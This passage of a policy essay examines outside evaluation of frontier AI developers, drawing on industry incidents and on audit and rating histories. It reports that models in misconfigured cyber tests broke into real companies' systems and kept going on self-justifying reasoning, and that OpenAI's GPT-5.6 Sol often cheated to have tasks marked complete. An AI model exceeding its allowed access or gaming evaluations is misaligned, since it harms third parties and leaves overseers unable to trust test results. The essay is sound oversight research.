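Governments in the network have unequal influence over testing. Adan and colleagues examined its three published joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to an evaluation and having authority over it. Their evidence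 comes from published documents, so it could miss work that the institutes did not report.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement under which the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls it the field's first partnership of this kind. Embedded evaluators might follow how a company trains a model, discusses a warning sign and decides whether to release the model, instead of getting a few days with the finished version.

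Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the potential conflict of interest.

Accenture's incentive is the opposite of a boiler insurer's, because it could lose business if its evaluators published something that put customers off Anthropic's products. This conflict of interest remains even though Accenture has a reputation to protect and a large consulting firm can afford to lose one client more easily than a small nonprofit can.

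On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Under these conditions, companies would embed several organisations with different expertise and give them the same level of access as highly privileged employees. Evaluators would be free to publish their findings with only limited and temporary redactions, would be protected against retaliation, and would have no "other significant commercial business" with the company.

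The letter does not mention Accenture or define "significant". On an ordinary reading, though, a partnership to spread a developer's products among large businesses would count as significant.

This level of access also creates risks for the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. A company might issue its own laptops to evaluators, log their activity and restrict what they copy. These precautions can prevent leaks, but the paper warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence.

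Evaluators' conversations with staff are a particular difficulty. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, promising evaluators frank conversations in a contract will achieve little if employees don't know what they may say.

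OpenAI announced its own first embedded assessors in November. One was Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it, but would not bar Goodfire from serving as an assessor on that basis. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Laws and the White House accord

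On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and signatories face no legal penalty for breaking it.

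CNBC reported that important questions remained open, including who would fund the evaluators, what access they would get and whom they would report to. A developer could therefore try to satisfy the pledge with a four-day model test or a year-long examination of the whole company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select. Some reformers want a separate body to assign the auditors.

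Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws existed, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. That fairly describes the duties in force in autumn 2026, but Illinois will make annual audits mandatory from 2028.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used that status as a defence in some lawsuits, a form of safe harbour that would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor.

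### Is any of these documents a reference point?

AEF-1 shows the clearest signs so far of becoming a reference point. SecureBio, METR and Transluce have used it in published evaluations, NPR used its 20-day figure to put OpenAI's offer in context, and Adan and colleagues drew on it for their definition of adequate access. People outside OpenAI can now use a published document to judge how the company treats its evaluators, which they could not easily do in 2023.

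However, much of this support comes from organizations with ties to the standard. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and Transluce's head of governance leads the forum behind it. It would be a stronger sign if a developer promised AEF-1's conditions in a contract, or if an insurer or legislature required them. The Astra agreement, which offered a quarter of the time AEF-1 describes, suggests that OpenAI did not feel bound by the standard.

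The assurance levels are still a proposal, although AAL-1 and AAL-2 could become convenient labels for buyers. The government network's guidance has official backing and may be useful in procurement, but it is only a few months old. The Frontier Model Forum's report probably comes closest to describing a de facto standard, because developers generally decide when outsiders test their models and for how long. The report gives outsiders little basis for judging a developer, since almost any amount of testing can count as appropriate.

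Illinois may change this. Its auditors will need criteria by 2028, and unless the state writes detailed ones, they are likely to look for an existing document. They could use AEF-1 to decide what access to request and which conflicts to disclose, but it was written for evaluations of AI systems and does not specify how safe a company has to be.

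## What goes wrong when one evaluator sets the standard?

AEF-1 describes how an evaluator should work, but not how many evaluators an industry needs. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous skills, so developers often turn to the same one. A mistake by that evaluator can affect all of those developers. Older industries have had other problems with dominant evaluators, including committee members who used a safety code against a competitor and regulators who relied on ratings they did not check.

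### One test environment, four developers

Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives a model an exercise in a simulated network, usually with the developer's ordinary safeguards switched off, to see what it can do without them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, testing before a release typically involves thousands of simulations, with results due in 48 to 72 hours.

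In 2026 several developers learned that some of these exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and a few broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first cases on 30 July, involving three organisations. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a case involving one real website. Meta confirmed the same week that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

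Adding these figures would not give the number of victims. The main scenario in Irregular's account used a made-up company whose name turned out to belong to a real one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe such a target, so the same company may appear in several of their reports. OpenAI treats two other episodes from that summer as separate. In one, its models broke out of its own test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other happened during a test by UK AISI.

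Irregular attributes all the disclosures to one issue, which it traces to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic writes that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The accounts may differ because Irregular focuses on the scenario that several clients shared, though it also blames most of the problems on internet access controls. A mistaken connection could affect more than one scenario, so Anthropic's description probably fits the whole set of incidents better. The dates also conflict, since Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places the incidents in May, but Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own from January. If that date is right, the problem existed for about six months before anyone noticed.

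Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six in which a model had broken into a real system. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular says such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connection itself. A developer that trusts its evaluator has less reason to check, and may see even less need when other clients trust the same evaluator.

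Sharing an evaluator also made the repair faster. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes Meta as saying that Irregular told it too. If the four developers had each used a different evaluator with a similar fault, Anthropic's discovery would have corrected only one evaluator.

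Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs and made sure the affected organisations knew. It now examines more runs by hand and plans to check before each run whether a fictional name belongs to someone. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble, and later set requirements for partners who test its unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on internet access with outside testers. Google's head of security engineering, quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the tests.

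The public learned of the fault later than the clients did. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google's disclosure came six weeks later. Irregular says it waited for its clients to comment first out of respect for their procedures. That is understandable for a contractor, but it left Google's customers unaware of a problem that Irregular had already reported to the relevant developers.

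A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms for this situation. The evaluator would record which version of the test environment each run used and whether the run had internet access. If it later found a serious fault, it would notify every client whose runs had used that version, even if someone else's test had revealed the fault. A client could also ask it to trace old runs. These terms would not have prevented the Irregular incidents, but they would have given each developer a quick answer about its own models.

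Irregular and its clients also disagree about what the incidents reveal. Irregular sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, and Google does not regard Gemini's conduct as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), noting that the model stopped in all three cases. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure, but in September it concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Both an evaluator and the developer whose model it tests have an interest in how people explain a failure in the test. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

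### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Irregular's mistake allowed tests to cause harm. A shared evaluator can also miss a hazard in every model it examines. Suppose five developers' models have the same hazard, and any evaluator has a 0.2 chance of missing it. If all five developers use one evaluator and it makes the same judgement about each model, it has a 0.2 chance of missing the hazard in all five models and otherwise finds it in all five. If they use five independent evaluators, some may find the hazard even when others miss it.

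| Developers whose evaluator misses the hazard | Chance with one shared evaluator | Chance with five independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.64% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.032% |

The last figure is 0.2 to the fifth power. The expected number of misses is one in both columns, because each of the five developers has a 0.2 chance of a miss either way. A developer that cares only about its own model therefore gains nothing if the industry uses more evaluators.

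The two arrangements differ in the chance that anyone finds the hazard, which is 80 per cent with the shared evaluator and 99.968 per cent with the independent ones. But a discovery protects the other developers only if they hear about it. If every finding reaches all five developers, the expected number left unaware falls to 0.0016 with independent evaluators and stays at one with the shared evaluator. If findings remain secret, the expected number is one in both cases, but the chance that at least one developer is unaware is 67 per cent with independent evaluators and 20 per cent with a shared one.

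The risk of letting one evaluator set the standard depends heavily on confidentiality agreements like the one that kept METR from sharing its findings on GPT-4. It also depends on whether five failures at once would be more than five times as bad as one, as they might be for an insurer.

### Market power and ASME v. Hydrolevel

An evaluator can also favour one company over another. In 1982 the US Supreme Court decided such a case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. It concerned low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the supply of fuel to a heating boiler when its water level falls too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller firm, sold a cutoff with a time delay, and early in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

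ASME's boiler code required a cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. The code did not mention time delays. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues discussed delays with the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler company, and then sent ASME a letter asking about them. The chairman drafted ASME's reply, and a member of ASME's staff sent it on the society's letterhead.

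The reply advised that a cutoff had to act immediately and that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to suggest that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel found out the following year and obtained a second letter confirming that the code did not prohibit delays, but it still met resistance from buyers.

Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the society had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The majority reasoned that people who appear to speak for ASME can use its reputation to damage their own competitors, and that ASME is in the best position to stop them. The dissenters objected to imposing this kind of liability on a non-profit society whose volunteers had acted for someone else's benefit.

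The two officials needed only an unofficial letter, not a change to the code or a falsified test, because ASME's opinion had no real competitor. By then 46 states had adopted its boiler code, so a buyer who doubted the letter could not simply choose a product that met a different code. It also matters who answers questions about a test. The Orange Book's single evaluation centre took comments before it issued an interpretation, which would have given a company in Hydrolevel's position a chance to object.

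This comparison does not currently hold for AI because an unfavourable letter from an evaluator would not make a model illegal to sell. That could change if insurers or governments begin to require a particular evaluation. A developer's investment in an evaluator that assesses its rivals, such as the stake Anthropic took in Goodfire, would then matter much more.

### Official dependence and credit ratings

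American financial regulators relied for more than 30 years on a few private evaluators, the credit rating agencies, which give opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to let brokers hold less capital against possible losses on bonds that had good ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

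The SEC did not define this term. Its staff decided which agencies qualified, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. They admitted only a handful of others over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the list to the original three. Meanwhile, other regulators wrote the same category into rules for banks, pension funds and other investors.

In a hypothetical example, a broker must hold $15 million against $100 million of unrated bonds, but only $7 million if an approved agency rates them highly. The rating frees $8 million for other uses, so it is valuable to the broker even if the broker thinks the agency's analysis is poor. A better analysis from an unapproved agency would free nothing. The law professor Frank Partnoy has described approved agencies as selling a "regulatory license", because customers are partly buying the right to more favourable treatment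 under the rules.

Moody's gave its highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. Banks and funds had bought such securities partly because the ratings lowered the cost of holding them or made them legally acceptable.

Regulators' reliance on ratings only partly explains these mistakes. Under the same rules, the agencies had a better record with ordinary company bonds. For the securities, they used poor assumptions about house prices, and the banks that created the securities chose and paid them. The rules mainly made the errors more damaging, by giving investors a reason to buy based on ratings and by protecting the approved agencies from competitors who might have rated the securities differently.

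Congress opened a formal route for new credit rating agencies in 2006, and in 2010 it told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The three largest agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. Underwriters Laboratories likewise kept most of its market after OSHA deleted its name from the regulations. Withdrawing official status evidently does much less to limit an evaluator's dominance than withholding it at the start.

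As introduced, California's SB 813 would have created something like the SEC's list for bodies that certify AI developers. Official dependence would be more dangerous with AI because an evaluator's mistakes can be harder to detect. A bond either pays or defaults, so within a few years outsiders can compare an agency's ratings with what happened. If an AI evaluator concludes that a model could not help someone build a weapon, nothing may ever happen that shows whether the conclusion was right, and regulators could rely on a poor evaluator for longer without knowing it was poor.

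### METR's time horizon

An industry can also come to depend on a measure that no law requires. METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization estimates the human time for each task, has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

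For example, a model might complete 90 per cent of tasks that take an expert ten minutes, 50 per cent of those that take four hours and 10 per cent of those that take two days. Its horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because the tasks were software tasks chosen so that METR could score them reliably, this does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours or do half of what an employee does in an afternoon.

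METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. The chart spread widely, but reports of it were not always accurate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) misstates the original doubling time as four months and also reports how often people misinterpret the chart.

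Forecasters rely heavily on METR's work. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other well-known charts of an approaching AI takeoff often depend on the same concept and data. He gives *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, as an example. A reader who consults several of these forecasts may think they confirm one another, when an error in METR's tasks could affect them all.

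Naam's own objection is that AI does much worse on real work than on tests. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of task its models complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Anthropic had not released comparable data. The OpenAI figures are evidence against using the time horizon to forecast what AI will do in an office, but they do not show that METR miscalculated, because employees' tasks are messier than test tasks.

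METR has been open about the measure's weaknesses. METR (2026) reported in January that the latest version included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The results had wide margins of error, and the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were in the collection. These weaknesses matter most for the newest models, because they complete nearly all the short tasks and can be compared only on the long ones.

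In an outside check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty.

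The most serious trouble came with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by trying to get a task marked as complete without doing it as METR intended. METR (2026) published three estimates in June, each based on a different way of scoring those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
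| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts eight long tasks, completes two honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 25 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 75 per cent if it counts as success. Discarding the four attempts that involved cheating gives 50 per cent, but from only four tasks. With several hundred long tasks, METR could discard such attempts and still have plenty of evidence, provided the model did not cheat on most of the tasks.

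METR warned that none of its three figures was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. To assess the model, METR had to use the long-term trend and also other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so the developer's own information mattered more when the independent measure failed.

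METR updated the measure in November. In the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The new tasks broaden the measure, but METR still relies on estimates of how long the longest ones would take a person.

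People increasingly depend on METR's judgement as well as its chart. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and according to METR it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers cannot rework the estimate from the published report, and METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

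### The case for a single evaluator

Results from one evaluator are easier to compare. If METR had counted Sol's cheating as failure while another organisation counted a rival model's cheating as success, buyers comparing the two time horizons would have seen a difference that reflected the scoring more than the models. METR applied three scoring rules to the same attempts and published the results side by side, so readers could see how much the choice of rule affected the result. One evaluator can also repeat a test under the same conditions each year, which makes a change in the score more likely to reflect a change in the models.

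Expertise is also scarce. METR says that its limited capacity means it may measure a new model late or not at all. Dividing its staff among five organisations would not produce more experts, and each organisation would have to build its own tasks and find people to time on them. In the example with five developers, suppose that pooling expertise cut the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected number of misses with a shared evaluator would fall from 1 to 0.5. The shared evaluator would then do better than five weaker ones that kept their findings secret, but worse than five that shared their findings with everyone, for which the expected number of misses would be 0.0016.

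Having a single evaluator also prevents shopping around for a favorable one. IBM could not take RACF to another laboratory after its low rating, whereas French officials could choose who evaluated their tachograph.

This last advantage depends on firms needing a result. Vendors could give up on the Orange Book's higher classes, and a frontier AI developer in most places can still decline outside testing. A sole evaluator known for strictness might therefore receive fewer invitations.

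## Are several evaluators safer than one?

When an industry has several evaluators, a firm that dislikes one result can look for another. Suppose the five independent evaluators from the earlier example, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing a hazard, all examine the same model. If the developer must publish every report, the chance that all five miss the hazard is 0.032 per cent. If it can choose to publish only one, it needs just one miss to have a clean report, and the chance of at least one miss is 67 per cent (1 minus 0.8 to the fifth power). With a single evaluator, the chance is 20 per cent. More evaluators can therefore make the public safer or less safe, depending on whether the developer controls which results people see.

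That calculation assumes honest evaluators. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient when the firms they examine choose and pay them, an objection Anderson raised about the Common Criteria laboratories. A lenient evaluator can also charge less, because it does less work. Two well-known scandals are weaker evidence of such leniency than they first appear.

### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from the mid-1980s. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001 Andersen's partners, who considered Enron's accounting aggressive, discussed whether to keep it as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million,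 and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

The Enron case shows that a respected auditor can approve badly misleading accounts for a client that pays it well. It is harder to show that the fees were the reason, because Enron's managers also hid information from Andersen. Enron had used Andersen for about 16 years, so it was not shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Andersen's reputation did suffer, but too late to help Enron's shareholders. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had collapsed. Its collapse left large companies with four big auditors instead of five.

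### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. To sell the implants in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Manufacturers could choose which notified body to use. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) notes that PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German company, to audit its quality system.

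TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had used the wrong silicone.

PIP became insolvent, so patients and distributors sued TÜV, and courts disagreed about its responsibility. In 2013, a German court found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and the law firm CMS (2017) reports that the ruling was upheld on appeal. A French commercial court ruled against TÜV the same year. *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* (Yeo, 2015) reports that an appeal court reversed that judgment and dismissed the claims of more than 3,000 people. In 2021, however, another French appeal court found TÜV negligent.

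In the German case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people can sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The court also held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices and records, although it must act if there is evidence of a problem.

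The PIP case shows that a company can pass audits of its quality system for years while selling a fraudulent product. It does not show that PIP chose TÜV for its leniency, or that TÜV overlooked anything to keep a client. PIP deceived its auditor, and an auditor chosen by the government could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and not checked the purchase records.

### The Gujarat experiment

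Neither scandal shows what an evaluator with different incentives would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by working with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The rules already included safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

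These safeguards had not made the reports reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one as a control group.

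| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The economists assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the experiment |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
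| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks |

A back-check measured the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some control plants without warning the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

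In the control group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. A reading slightly below the limit suits a dishonest auditor because it passes the plant without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance.

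The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, leaving roughly one reading in twenty falsely reported as compliant. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

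The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably cut their pollution because accurate reports exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but for readings more than ten times the limit it usually issued a closure notice or had the electricity cut off.

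The evidence on emissions is less secure than that on reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings almost halves the estimated reduction. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the same plants had poor records. They tentatively estimate the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

### Which change mattered most?

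The experiment cannot show whether several evaluators are safer than one, because every plant in the treatment group got all four changes. Testing every combination of the changes would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which are too small to give useful estimates.

The changes also probably work better together. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings. If there are back-checks but the plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor can still win business by being lenient. An assigned auditor with a very low fee cannot afford to measure anything.

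Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the economists did not randomise it separately, so another change at those plants at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had an effect of their own. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the package, but it does not show that central payment or random assignment would work alone.

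Gujarat had plenty of evaluators throughout, with 42 audit firms working in the first year. The new arrangement assigned work at random among the firms that signed up, in proportion to their capacity, so plants could no longer reward a favourable report. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Boiler insurance is close to an exception, since the insurer employed the inspector and lost money if he was wrong.

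### From smokestacks to AI developers

A smokestack is much easier to audit than an AI developer. Gujarat had a fixed particle limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same equipment could repeat the measurement a few days later. A large gap between the two readings suggested an error or a lie. Two honest AI evaluators, however, can disagree simply because they ran the test differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside a test's specific settings.

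This makes the Gujarat bonus difficult to copy. Rewarding AI evaluators for matching a back-check could lead them to imitate the checker's method instead of trying one that might find something new. A better back-check would repeat part of the original evaluation exactly, on the same version of the model, to confirm that the evaluator did what it reported. A separate evaluator could then look for hazards by other methods.

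The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants facing that risk were the ones that cut their pollution. Most AI developers face no comparable penalty for a bad result, so more truthful reports might change their behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

Assigning evaluators is also harder in AI. Any certified audit firm could measure a textile plant's waste water, but a biology evaluator cannot replace a cybersecurity one. An AI evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing. Longer assignments would save effort but give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly.

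### An oversight board

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private, non-profit corporation decides which firms can audit companies listed on American stock markets, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of directors, rather than the managers, now appoints them. Three former chairmen of the SEC recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require this.

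In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a board that would develop methods for auditing AI and keep them up to date. They argue that publishing more fixed standards is harmful because the standards conflict with one another and soon become obsolete. For example, they note that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. They also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models and runs its safety work, because auditors cannot always detect a problem in the finished product.

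Customers cannot tell whether an evaluator did careful work, and competition does not solve this problem. A board with powers like the accounting board's would address it, because inspectors could read the evaluator's records and repeat some of its tests. The accounting board's budget was about $400 million in 2025. An AI board should cost much less because it would have far fewer firms to inspect, but it would need to hire from the small group of experts who now test models.

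The strongest objection is that the board's mistakes would affect every evaluator at once. If it required a method that could not detect a hazard, five evaluators using the method would all miss it, and the earlier calculation for a single shared evaluator would apply. The board could reduce this danger by setting rules on evidence and conflicts of interest but letting evaluators choose their own tests.

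An overseer's confidential plans can also leak to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections from current and former employees of the accounting board. KPMG staff then went back over some of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct. A firm that knows which files inspectors will open can pass an inspection without improving the rest of its work, though this episode does not show that the board made audits worse.

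### Accreditation

Accreditation is a more modest remedy. Evaluators would have to pass a check before starting work and periodically afterward, so buyers would no longer have to judge each one themselves.

Accreditation could fill a gap in the White House accord of September 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may assess a developer or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but her point about the accord is easy to check and would apply to Anthropic's arrangement with its business partner Accenture.

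Desai warns that assessments could become too expensive for small AI companies. Small evaluators face a similar difficulty, because a nonprofit with ten researchers would have to spend a larger share of its time on applications and reviews than an accounting firm would. There may also be too few qualified people. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, cites a substantial gap between demand for responsible AI experts and supply, and recommends more investment in training. Strict requirements could worsen the shortage at first.

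The strongest objection to relying on accreditation comes from Gujarat. The government had already certified the auditors there, and its rules required each team to include people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. They knew how to measure pollution but reported false readings because their clients paid for them, and further proof of competence would not have changed this. Accreditation could help more if the accrediting body ran back-checks and regularly excluded evaluators that failed them.

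Even a competent and honest evaluator can answer too narrow a question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and an accredited auditor would have had to work within it too.

### A clearinghouse

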